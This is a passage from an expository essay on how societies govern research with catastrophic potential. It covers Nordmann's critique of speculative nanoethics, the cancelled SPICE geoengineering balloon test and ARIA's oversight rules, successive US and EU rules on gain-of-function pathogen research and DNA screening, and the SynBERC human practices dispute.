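*If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) makes the best-known philosophical case for focusing on present problems. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, was writing mainly about human enhancement, but he also used molecular manufacturing as an example.

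The argument starts with a conditional that Nordmann accepts. If people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was tantamount to murder. In the next step the "if" disappears, and anyone who doubts that research will conquer ageing becomes complicit in murder now, although nobody has produced evidence that the treatment is coming. A merely possible future has become grounds for an immediate response, which draws attention away from problems that already exist. In the same way, the possibility that molecular manufacturing will arrive within 20 to 50 years becomes a reason to start reorganising the economy for an age of abundance.

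Nordmann describes several habits that make this step look reasonable. One is to extend a trend indefinitely. Another, the most relevant to assemblers, is to confuse what the laws of nature allow with what people can actually build. A third is to reverse the burden of proof, so that anyone who does not prepare for a possibility must first show that it will not happen. Nordmann's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that ruling out human-level artificial intelligence by 2050 would be a big assumption. The example is weaker today because Bostrom's point now looks like common sense.

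He objects to ethics of this kind for three reasons. It relies on credulity, it wastes ethical concern, which is "a scarce resource", and its questions make no sense, because we cannot judge a transformed human being from our present standpoint. The first two objections apply to grey goo, but the third does not, since everyone understands what it would mean for all life to die.

Still, Nordmann accepts some concerns about the future. He contrasts speculative ethics with the debate on global warming, in which people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it. He also accepts that a scenario deserves scrutiny if it underlies currently funded research. A proposal to make a virus more contagious would easily pass that test, whereas grey goo would have failed it in 2007, because molecular manufacturing did not yet have even a research plan. His argument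 is therefore a weaker reason to ignore catastrophes in general than it may appear. However, as Miles Brundage remarked in Beckstead (2014), *A conversation with Miles Brundage*, scholars of responsible innovation took the whole episode as a warning against considering distant futures.

### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that how much is at stake matters more than whether an issue is speculative. A bad enough outcome can be worth preparing for even when it is very unlikely. Ethicists who considered only current or probable problems would also leave scientists without guidance until late in a technology's development, which is the difficulty Collingridge had described.

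Roache's reply is right in principle but hard to apply to grey goo. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would have justified a modest study, but nobody had any basis for that figure, and the true chance could have been a thousand times smaller.

Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum had defended a more radical view in 2004. They thought disbelief was a greater obstacle to preventing a catastrophe than uncertainty, because people often fail to act on disasters they know about but do not really believe in. They proposed treating the catastrophe as part of a fixed future, vividly enough that people would act to avert it. This is very close to what Nordmann calls a mistake, except that Dupuy and Grinbaum recommend doing it deliberately. Their approach might well motivate people, but it does not help them choose which catastrophe to believe in, and in 2004 there was more reason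 to choose a pandemic than grey goo.

Critics had complained that most nanoethics was too futuristic, and DEEPEN, a European research project, had urged the field to "Move away from speculative debate!" As a compromise, Grunwald, a philosopher who works on technology assessment, suggested treating such work as exploratory philosophy, which examines ideas and assumptions at an early stage, rather than as applied ethics, which should guide decisions now. This would have kept a place for remote scenarios without diverting urgent attention from toxicology.

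### Was it right to drop the scenario?

It was reasonable to give grey goo a low priority. By 2006 nobody could build an assembler or had a plan for building one, and Drexler no longer thought that molecular manufacturing required machines that could replicate out of control. But nanoparticles were already reaching workers and consumers and had harmed laboratory animals, so it made sense to spend most of the money on studying their risks.

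Dropping the subject without answering Congress was much less reasonable. The committee could have written in a page or two that self-replicating machines were not a present danger, and listed the experimental results that should reopen the question. One per cent of the safety budget, about $385,000 a year, might have paid for a few people to watch for those results.

The neglect of weapons was probably a worse mistake. Drexler still considered deliberate misuse a serious danger, Macoubrie's participants put military uses first, and Congress had asked about defensive technologies. Rosalyn Berne, an ethicist, told the workshop that between 26 and 32 per cent of the federal nanotechnology programme's funds went to military purposes. Ethicists could have examined this research even under Nordmann's test, because it was already being funded. But the committee left the subject to the workshop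 proceedings, and its chapter on responsible development does not discuss weapons.

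## A cancelled climate engineering experiment in Britain

In 2011 British research funders used responsible innovation to decide whether an outdoor experiment could go ahead. The experiment was almost harmless in itself, but it was part of a project on cooling the planet. The reviewers had more power than the ethicists of the Human Genome Project, because the funders withheld the experiment's money until the review was complete.

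### Cooling the Earth with particles

Solar radiation management (SRM) would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. The best-known proposal imitates large volcanic eruptions. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo threw particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather, and the global temperature fell by about 0.5 °C for several months. *Solar Radiation Management and the Governance of Hubris* (Owen, 2014) describes proposals to do this by releasing several million tonnes of sulphur a year at a height of about 20 km, and cost is unlikely to prevent such a release.

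SRM would not remove carbon dioxide from the air, so the oceans would keep getting more acidic and people would have to keep replacing the particles, perhaps for centuries. Owen writes that if they stopped suddenly, temperatures could rise five to ten times as fast as under gradual warming. The world has recently warmed by roughly 0.2 °C a decade, so this could mean a rise of 1 to 2 °C in ten years.

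SRM could also alter rainfall, including tropical monsoons, and set states against each other. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer, described a scenario in which China tries SRM because its monsoon is failing, India's monsoon then fails, and India blames China.

A famine in India followed by a war between two nuclear powers could well be a global catastrophe, though nobody can say how likely it is. But people study SRM as a way to limit climate change, which is also a large danger, so rejecting it could cost lives too. Hunt compared SRM to chemotherapy, which is unpleasant but better than dying of cancer.

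### The balloon and the hose

In 2009 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, recommended public funding for research on climate engineering. The following March, three research councils led by EPSRC held a five-day "sandpit", where scientists devised projects together and competed for a fixed sum. One of the two winners was SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), led by Matt Watson, a volcanologist at Bristol. The team wanted to find out which particles to use, how to get them into the stratosphere, and what they would do to the climate.

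Few people at the sandpit had much experience of the subject. In *Experiment Earth*, a book about the years he spent studying the project, Stilgoe quotes an engineer who admitted knowing nothing about climate science on arrival.

The outdoor test accounted for about a tenth of SPICE's budget. The team planned to raise a balloon 1 km above an empty field in Norfolk, pump about 150 litres of water (two bathfuls) up a hose, and spray it as mist. The engineers would watch how the balloon and hose moved in the wind, and use the results to improve computer models of a system twenty times as high.

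Two university ethics committees raised no objection. One replied that the project met ethical research standards because it involved no animals or human subjects. This correctly answered the question such committees ask, but it did not address the climate.

### The stage gate

In product development, companies use stage gates to decide whether to give a project its next round of funding. One of the sandpit's mentors suggested a stage gate for the outdoor test, and the councils agreed. Owen, a co-author of the 2013 framework for responsible innovation, drew up five criteria based on its four dimensions.

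The panel met on 15 June 2011 under Phil Macnaghten, another of the framework's authors. It consisted of two social scientists, an atmospheric scientist, an engineer who knew about high-altitude balloons, and an adviser to an environmental campaign group. For each criterion they could recommend a pass, a pass once the team had done more work, or a fail. The final decision lay with the councils. Stilgoe lists the results:

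| Criterion | Recommendation | Further work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test is safe, and the team has identified and managed the main risks | Pass | None |
| 2. The test complies with the relevant regulations | Pass | None |
| 3. The team communicates the project's nature and purpose clearly | Pass pending more work | A communications strategy, a commitment to two-way communication, and a briefing on "sticky questions" |
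| 4. The team has described future uses and their effects, and will review them as more information emerges | Pass pending more work | More on the questions to settle before the test, and a literature review of SRM's risks, uncertainties and opportunities, including social and ethical ones |
| 5. The team has ways of finding out what the public and interested groups think | Pass pending more work | A survey of who the interested groups are, and discussions with them |

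At the start of the meeting, the councils ruled out discussing whether they should have funded SPICE at all. Owen considers this a serious limitation and thinks they should have applied the framework at the sandpit, when they were choosing what to fund. He and Macnaghten had already written in *Nature* that the framework should have been in place before anyone conceived the project. Watson quoted their article and broadly agreed in *Good governance for geoengineering* (2011), a post on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer.

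### Postponement and cancellation

On 7 September 2011 Macnaghten advised EPSRC to postpone the test until the team had met the remaining three criteria. A week later the team announced the test at a press conference, with EPSRC's encouragement. Watson later complained that the scientists had needed clearer signals about the stage gate.

The councils announced a delay on 26 September, the same day they received a letter from more than 50 campaign groups demanding that they cancel the project. The groups called it "a dangerous distraction" from cutting emissions, and warned that the technology would probably make international conflict over the climate more likely. *Nature* reported the delay as a response to these objections. Stilgoe says the councils had made their decision before the letter arrived. But in his chronology, the SPICE team warned EPSRC three days earlier that a letter was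 likely, so the prospect of it may have had some influence.

The team also told EPSRC about a patent application. Three days before the sandpit began, Peter Davidson, one of its mentors, had applied for a patent on a balloon-and-hose delivery system, naming two SPICE researchers as inventors. According to Stilgoe, the rest of the team found out while preparing answers to the panel's questions. Davidson had told the organisers about his earlier work with the engineers and had stayed out of key decisions, and an EPSRC review found no evidence that anyone had steered public money for their own benefit. Hunt said that patents were normal in engineering and that he would be much more afraid of oil companies getting them first. The application still made it harder for the team to present SPICE as research into something they hoped nobody would ever use.

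Watson cancelled the test in spring 2012 and gave three reasons in The Reluctant Geoengineer's *Testbed news* (2012). No international agreements covered such research, and Watson felt that even a harmless demonstration was premature, though many colleagues disagreed. The patent application created a potential conflict of interest. Discussing both problems properly would also take so long that the test results would come too late to be much use for the computer models.

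Some rules did exist. In 2010 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity had agreed to restrict climate engineering that might affect biodiversity. But their decision was not binding, and it exempted small studies in controlled settings without defining "small".

Durham University, where Macnaghten worked, later took some of the credit. *Governing science and technology responsibly*, its submission to the REF, a national assessment of research, describes the framework as "resulting in the withdrawal of the trial". This is roughly right, but the panel never rejected the trial. Its conditions caused much of the delay, and work on meeting them helped to reveal the patent application. Hunt said more bluntly that the team had had enough of waiting for EPSRC's permission.

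### Who assessed the dangers of deployment?

The panel assessed the hazard of the test itself, using the team's list of risks and statement of regulatory compliance. It considered the direction of the research only in part, because it could not discuss whether the councils should have funded SPICE.

The fourth criterion asked the scientists to describe how people might use their work, what effects this might have, and what social, political and ethical questions might arise on the way to deployment. The panel judged whether they had done this well enough, but did not itself assess the dangers of altered rainfall, abrupt warming or war. The criteria did not require anyone to estimate the probability of a failed monsoon, and they set no level of danger at which the research should stop, so a team could in principle have passed by thoroughly describing a catastrophe that its work might cause.

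This is reasonable for the physical dangers. Five people at a meeting could not have calculated the effects of SRM on the world's rainfall, and finding out about those effects was one of SPICE's aims, so demanding the answers before allowing the research would have been circular. The same defence does not work for conflict between states, which was not among SPICE's three aims. Owen's account of the panel does not mention a specialist in international relations.

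Members of the public did discuss the political dangers. Owen describes focus groups in which almost everyone was willing to allow the SPICE test but very few were comfortable with deployment. In a separate study, participants doubted that scientists could foresee the side effects or that democratic governments could jointly control the technology, and they thought it would make conflict more likely. They became more sceptical as they learned more.

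Owen concludes that it is a mistake to regulate this research mainly by its direct physical risk, because people also object to its purpose. One of Stilgoe's interviewees made a similar point: "The purpose was the problem." The objection to purpose explains the opposition well but is less helpful for deciding which experiments to allow, since all SRM research has much the same purpose.

David Keith, a leading SRM researcher, made a more useful criticism in a BBC interview that Stilgoe quotes. He pointed out that getting material into the stratosphere was already cheap, and that the real problems were the environmental risks and who would control the technology. The balloon test addressed neither problem. On this view, funders worried about catastrophe should favour experiments that reveal dangers over those that make deployment easier.

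Hunt argued that SRM was so cheap that some country would eventually use it, with or without an international agreement, and that it was better to do careful research first. This is a good reason to study SRM's effects, but it does much less to justify developing a better hose.

The cancellation probably did little to reduce the danger. The rest of SPICE continued, and the engineers flew kites instead. Watson acknowledged that aircraft that could inject sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere already existed.

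### Outdoor experiments since SPICE

Research on SRM has since grown considerably. *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing from the UK Parliament's science and technology office (POST), puts worldwide funding from 2007 to 2025 at about $340 million, half of it public. The research still has no dedicated, binding international framework. The British government does not favour using SRM but supports responsible research on it.

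The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder, supports much of the British research through a £56.8 million programme with 22 teams. Five of them plan small outdoor experiments. Watson leads another team, which is developing drones to fly through volcanic eruptions. Symes (2026), who directs the programme, argues in *Exploring Climate Cooling* that any risk from the research should be weighed against the risks of the 2.8 °C or more of warming that current policies are leading to.

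ARIA's *Programme oversight + governance* contains rules that would have prevented some of SPICE's problems. Teams sign a binding pledge to publish their experimental data and let other researchers use their patents for free. They may not release toxic materials, and an experiment's effects must disappear within 24 hours or be fully reversible. Teams must also consult local people and commission an independent environmental and legal assessment. If local support is insufficient, ARIA puts the experiment on hold.

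An independent committee, which includes Stilgoe, then reviews the experiment's scientific value, risks, public engagement and "broader societal impacts". ARIA's chief executive makes the final decision and must publicly explain any disagreement with the committee. Committee members are free to criticise the decision.

In December 2025 ARIA's Oversight Committee recommended funding a Cambridge-led experiment in Arctic Canada that pumps seawater onto sea ice to slow its summer melting. The committee's conditions were that ARIA confirm the experiment complied with the law and Indigenous rights, and that the team keep working with local communities. Symes reported in April 2026 that this work was under way and that another team was still researching how to brighten clouds over the Great Barrier Reef. The other three teams were still looking for sites, and none had confirmed one in Britain. OKDiario's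 *The sky could become a climate shield* reports that a Manchester team will not spray seawater outdoors before 2028.

ARIA also funds research on the politics of deployment. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes two studies led by the Centre for Future Generations, in which strategic competition and national sovereignty tended to drive negotiations more than concern for the climate, and scientific experts were often sidelined. These studies come closer to examining conflict between states than anything SPICE's panel attempted. But ARIA's published approval process does not require such studies before an experiment goes ahead, or specify what finding about deployment would lead ARIA to stop an experiment.

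ARIA's rules apply only to the teams it funds. The newsletter *Solar Geoengineering in 2025* reports that Stardust, an American-Israeli company, has raised $75 million, about as much as ARIA's whole programme. Stardust planned to start controlled experiments in the air in April 2026 and hopes to deploy particles in the stratosphere by the end of the decade.

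## Bird flu experiments and the security rules for dangerous research

In 2011, two teams of virologists were trying to publish studies in which they had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. British reviewers were then deciding whether to allow a less dangerous experiment, which would spray water from a balloon over a field in Norfolk. America's NIH had helped to fund both bird flu projects, and no panel had withheld the money while it considered the consequences. Outsiders began to debate the risk only after the teams had made the viruses.

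### The dispute over publication

H5N1 influenza mainly infects birds. By 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, although doctors had probably missed many mild cases. It hardly ever passed from one person to another, and Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin wanted to know whether it could evolve to spread between people. They used ferrets because the animals' respiratory systems resemble ours (US Government Accountability Office, *High Risk Research*, 2026). If a strain spread as easily as seasonal flu and kept even a small part of H5N1's lethality, its escape could cause a global catastrophe.

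The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee of outside experts, to review the two manuscripts. In December 2011 the board advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general findings but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board could only advise, and it mainly considered whether publication would help somebody make a weapon. The experiments were already finished, so the board could not affect the separate decision of whether to do them at all.

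The advice was hard to follow because nobody had a system for giving the missing details only to the health officials and scientists who needed them. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reversed its advice in March, after reading revised manuscripts and hearing that the findings might help people watch for dangerous strains in nature. It voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

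In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which ended up lasting a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released two documents on new rules in February 2013, a month after the pause ended. As in 1974, the scientists had stopped their own work voluntarily, but this time officials wrote most of the rules, whereas the biologists at Asilomar had drafted their own containment rules.

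### American rules from 2012 to 2017

The United States has changed its rules repeatedly since then:

| Rule | What triggers review | Who reviews | What the public learns | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use policies, 2012 and 2014 | One of 15 listed agents and toxins, combined with one of seven kinds of experiment | The funding agency and, under the 2014 policy, the researcher's institution | The rules, but little about individual reviews | The funding agency |
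| Funding pause, 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful | Agency officials, for exemptions only | Much of the debate about future rules | The government, as funder |
| Review framework, 2017 | Work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential | The funding agency, then a panel in the health department | The criteria, but little about the reviewers or how they apply them | The funding agency |
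| Dual-use and pandemic pathogen policy, 2024 | A longer list of agents, or work that could give a pathogen pandemic potential | The researcher, institution and funding agency, plus a departmental panel for pandemic pathogens | Few details of risky projects | The funding agency or department |
| Executive order, 2025 | Seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility, if they could have "significant societal consequences" | Agency heads, with the White House science office reviewing exceptions | A promised public source of information on projects | Funding agencies, on White House instructions |
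| Replacement policy, 2026 | Much the same seven outcomes, for any biological agent | The researcher, institution and funding agency, then a single federal board | An annual report on the board's recommendations | The funding agency, which must refuse "dangerous" work |

The first dual-use policy appeared in the same week that the advisory board reversed its advice on H5N1. Under it, federal agencies had to check research on listed agents for experiments that someone could misuse, such as work that would make the Ebola virus more harmful. An agency could ask for changes, restrict what researchers published, or end the funding. The 2014 policy required institutions to look for such experiments too.

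In October 2014, laboratory accidents rather than fears about weapons led the government to pause funding for the riskiest work on three kinds of virus. That summer, its laboratories had potentially exposed staff to live anthrax, shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and found forgotten vials of smallpox. Officials also commissioned two studies to help them decide what research to allow.

The company Gryphon Scientific estimated the risks in a report of about a thousand pages. It quantified the risks of laboratory accidents but described the benefits mostly in words, and it left the advisory board to weigh the two. In the ethical analysis, the bioethicist Michael Selgelid asked whether the research was important enough to justify its risks, whether safer methods could answer the same question, who would bear the risks, and whether the decision was democratic. Advocates of RRI ask similar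 questions, but Selgelid was applying them to a possible pandemic at a government's request. The advisory board also debated the issue in public meetings. In 2016 it concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, and that some studies should not go ahead.

The health department's 2017 framework kept part of this by requiring its panel to consider whether an experiment was "ethically justifiable", as well as safe and scientifically worthwhile. But the panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years. A funding agency first had to decide that a project was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen, so a dangerous proposal could miss the ethics review altogether. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) criticised the department's oversight of such research. *HHS oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report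 finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, quotes the auditors' conclusion that the framework allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations".

### From closer review to a ban

COVID-19 and suspicion about American-funded research in Wuhan led the Biden administration to revise the rules in May 2024. The new policy covered more experiments than the old one, but fewer than an earlier draft would have, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed at how little the public would learn about risky projects.

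That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump signed an order to replace it the day before. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) warns of "widespread mortality" and aims to prevent "catastrophic consequences", which is plainer language about mass death than anything in AREA or the European Commission's list of RRI themes. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* describes how NIH stopped accepting applications for dangerous gain-of-function research two days after the order. In June, NIH suspended funding for existing projects.

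The order gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition. The ban would almost certainly cover the 2011 ferret experiments.

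Research that only "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes may still receive funding. The researcher first declares in writing whether a project falls into either category, and an official at the institution certifies the application. If the project is potentially dangerous, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps the researcher assess its risks and benefits and plan safeguards. The funding agency passes the assessment to a new federal board, which should normally make a recommendation within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no danger. A researcher or a whole institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

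The policy is strict, but its boundaries are unclear. It bans research that poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome and requires review of research that "could potentially" lead to it, but never explains how the two differ. It also permits potentially dangerous research after review, yet defines a risk mitigation plan in a way that rules out using one to carry out that research.

Under the policy's definitions, an experiment does not have "the potential" for an outcome that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. Suppose an experiment has a one in 1,000 chance of producing a pandemic virus, the virus would then have a one in 1,000 chance of escaping, and an escape would kill 100 million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths, but reviewers might reasonably decide that the experiment falls outside the rules. Yet the harms that count as serious include trade losses for an important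 farm product and a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. The policy therefore covers many harms far smaller than a global catastrophe and may miss some experiments that could cause one.

Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to issue guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the guidance and the review system are in place. Separate rules still cover accident prevention, and in August NIH (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with a biosafety policy for all biohazards.

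### Europe's two sets of checks

The European Union has no comparable ban. Applicants to Horizon Europe, its main research programme, complete one self-assessment on ethics and another on security. The ethics guidance mostly covers research participants, personal data, animals and the environment, but applicants must also say whether someone could misuse the materials, methods or findings. If so, they must explain how the project will prevent this. Ethics experts can then set conditions or find the project unacceptable, in which case the Commission must reject it.

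The security form also covers misuse, along with classified information. If a proposal looks sensitive, the Commission can send it to security experts from the member states, who may recommend restricting access to the results or not funding the work. A virologist may therefore have to describe the same danger to two sets of reviewers, neither of which normally publishes its assessments. Neither form has a separate question about harm on a catastrophic scale.

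Horizon Europe's regulation rules out funding, on ethical grounds, for human reproductive cloning, heritable changes to the human genome, and the creation of human embryos solely for research, but its list of these exclusions does not include making a pathogen more contagious.

European governments can also use export controls, which treat some technical knowledge like weapons components. In 2012 the Dutch government told Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his H5N1 paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling whether such papers require one. Unlike the American advisory board, the licensing officials had legal power, but they too became involved only after the experiment was over.

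### Weapons and DNA orders

The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but it binds states and does not assign anyone to review university grant applications. Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* that international treaties are poorly suited to overseeing individuals and small groups.

Screening DNA orders is a more direct way to stop such people. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. Most of the industry did this voluntarily when Trump and colleagues were writing. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone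 else?*, these suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), and laboratory machines that print DNA must refuse unauthorised jobs. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, who would include most would-be terrorists. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that the American requirements could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

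### The virologists' case

Anthony Fauci, who then headed NIH's infectious disease institute, defended the H5N1 work in 2012, arguing that a pandemic was more likely to begin in nature than in a laboratory and that scientists needed to stay ahead of the threat. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist, replies in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had compared the risks with the benefits before the experiments began. He also says that virology had never predicted a pandemic, and that the next one came from a coronavirus, not H5N1.

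Fauci may well have been right that nature is the larger danger, but the research could still do more harm than good. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance each year of a natural flu pandemic, and the research would reduce its death toll by 1 per cent. On average, that saves as many lives as cutting the annual chance of a pandemic by one in 10,000. If the research has more than a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing an equally bad pandemic, which is only a hundredth of the natural risk, it would cause more deaths on average than it prevents.

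Much depends on how useful the experiments are. GAO reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. Seven said that such research had advanced knowledge of pathogens, though one of them called the advances incremental. The sources disagreed about whether the research had helped to produce vaccines or treatments. Some said it had contributed to experimental vaccines that spread by themselves from animal to animal, which might stop a virus before it reached people.

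The coronavirus research that GAO describes partly supports each side. In 2013 scientists reported that a coronavirus from a horseshoe bat could infect human cells, and a 2015 study with an engineered virus added to the evidence. Virologists had therefore identified the right family of viruses years before COVID-19, so Wain-Hobson's verdict on their record seems a little harsh. But GAO classed only the 2015 study as gain-of-function research of concern, and the 2013 finding came from a virus found in nature.

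The objections to the 2026 policy are more practical. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but complains that the definitions are broad, the penalties high and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous work ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would rather invest in safe facilities and training than risk banning research that helps to detect and treat disease (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Even Lipsitch thinks the policy could be anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, depending on how agencies apply it (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

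The government answers that the policy does not prohibit the development of essential medical products. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, opposes making new threats in the laboratory but says scientists can and should keep studying dangerous natural viruses. When the Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, earlier work on the natural virus had already shown that it passed between people only with difficulty.

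That distinction is sound but harder to apply than Wain-Hobson suggests. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice so they can test a drug on the animals. This changes the range of hosts the virus infects, one of the seven outcomes, so the researcher must judge whether the adapted virus could seriously harm society. With five years of funding at stake, some will probably drop useful and fairly safe experiments.

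### How well the security route works

Security rules give officials the power to stop an experiment, which the ethicists of the Human Genome Project never had. Trump and colleagues recommend RRI where government oversight falls short, but they write that such measures "are not intended to block research or publication of results". Some experiments should be blocked, so RRI alone would not be enough.

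This power is limited because most of it depends on federal funding. Separate laws restrict who may hold certain dangerous agents, regardless of who funds the work. But the 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow its review procedures, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require new legislation. The 2025 order had called for a strategy on privately funded work within 180 days. The new policy leaves it to a working group to explore further measures on such work.

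Lists of agents have been another weakness. Researchers can easily see what a list covers, but it won't include a newly created or newly discovered pathogen. The health department added certain engineered combinations of the SARS and COVID-19 viruses to its list of controlled agents only in November 2021, almost two years into the pandemic. Delay can be reasonable. MeriTalk reports that officials worried that listing a new pathogen during an emergency would burden the clinics trying to diagnose and treat it. The 2026 policy moves away from lists for reviewing grants. That is probably right for catastrophic risk, but it is also why microbiologists find the rules so vague.

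The rules have tended to follow a scandal or disaster, which would be too late for an engineered pandemic. The H5N1 papers prompted the first dual-use policies, laboratory accidents prompted the 2014 pause, and COVID-19 prompted the 2024 policy. Officials did think ahead in the years after 2014, but only after stopping the research.

Secrecy lets reviewers discuss how somebody might misuse an experiment without publishing instructions, and it lets intelligence agencies tell them things they would not tell an open panel. But officials have also withheld information that would help nobody build a weapon. In January 2026 GAO recommended that the health department publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the number of higher-risk projects. The department neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation. The 2025 order promised public information about individual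 research programmes and awards, but the 2026 policy requires only the board's annual report on its recommendations.

Few outsiders take part in the decisions. The agencies that fund the research will set up the new "independent third-party" board, which will consist of officials and experts. Its required fields include ethics, microbiology, law enforcement and national security, but it need not include a member of the public. Institutions are encouraged, but not required, to put local residents on their own committees, although those residents would be among the first to suffer from a leak. Some social scientists distrust the security framing altogether, but one can accept that framing and still think that people who bear a risk should have some say in whether to take it.

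Reviewing one project at a time can also hide the total danger. If 100 laboratories each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic, a reviewer might find each one acceptable. Together they would have about a 1 per cent chance each year, or nearly 10 per cent over a decade. The US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly recommended a single federal body to assess the combined risk from high-containment laboratories, including privately funded work on pathogens with pandemic potential. As of December 2025, the government had not created one.

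## Social scientists in synthetic biology and the dispute over bioweapons

The American pathogen rules give social scientists only a small role, but in synthetic biology funders put them inside research centres almost from the start. Synthetic biologists want to design living things the way engineers design circuits, from standard parts that behave predictably. If they succeed, many more people will be able to make useful organisms, and perhaps dangerous ones.

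The field's leading researchers discussed this danger early, at a meeting at Berkeley in May 2006. UCSF's *Scientists ponder human impacts synthetic biology* (2006) quotes a *Nature* report that they hoped self-regulation would "stave off attempts to set controls or limits on the field".

### Human practices at SynBERC

The Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) opened the same year. Jay Keasling, a chemical engineer at Berkeley, directed it, and its members included laboratories at Harvard, MIT and the University of California, San Francisco. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the centre on condition that it included work on ethics. Keasling agreed, although neither he nor the NSF had a clear idea of what the ethicists would do.

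The job went to Paul Rabinow, a Berkeley anthropologist, and Gaymon Bennett, who had worked on the ethics of stem cell research. They called their part of the centre "human practices", and it became one of SynBERC's four main lines of research.

They chose the new name to set their work apart from ELSI. The group's own web page, *Rabinow lab* on OpenWetWare, describes ELSI researchers as working outside the science and "downstream" of it, where they cannot identify problems as they emerge. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, Rabinow and Bennett argued that ethicists and biologists shared the same problems, that they should adjust their basic work habits to tackle them together, and that observation, advice and oversight were not enough.

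In his slides *Human Practices*, Rabinow proposed measuring success by "flourishing", an idea from Greek ethics about what makes a good life. For a biologist, this meant asking what it is to be a scientist in a public university, beyond having a career and stock options. The question was much broader than those ELSI researchers usually asked, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to go ahead with a particular experiment.

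The group added preparedness, the ability to cope with unforeseen events, to safety and security. Several biologists favoured "safety by design". George Church's laboratory at Harvard, for example, was working on a minimal genome with built-in controls based on DNA units that do not exist in nature. Rabinow and Bennett thought such safeguards useful, but only against the part of the problem that technology could solve. If biologists treated the safeguards as sufficient, they would mainly provide reassurance. Rabinow and Bennett also thought that the Asilomar model of self-regulation suited the 1970s better than a world in which the internet had spread materials and expertise widely.

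This was a good criticism. Engineering cells to die outside the laboratory protects people from an accident, but somebody who wants to cause harm can leave the safeguard out.

### Why the collaboration broke down

In March 2010 the NSF reported that some of SynBERC's research on security and risk seemed "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", and called for a change of leadership. Six months later the bioengineer Drew Endy replaced Rabinow, who stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left.

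GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a reprint of a *New York Times* report, gives both sides of the dispute. Rabinow said that he had suggested practical ways to improve security and preparedness in memos, papers and conversations with Keasling, and that the centre had largely ignored his proposals. He called the scientists "profoundly irresponsible" and warned that somebody could modify a virus and release it on an aeroplane or in a subway. He also worried that DNA suppliers could not tell what a customer would make by joining harmless-looking sequences.

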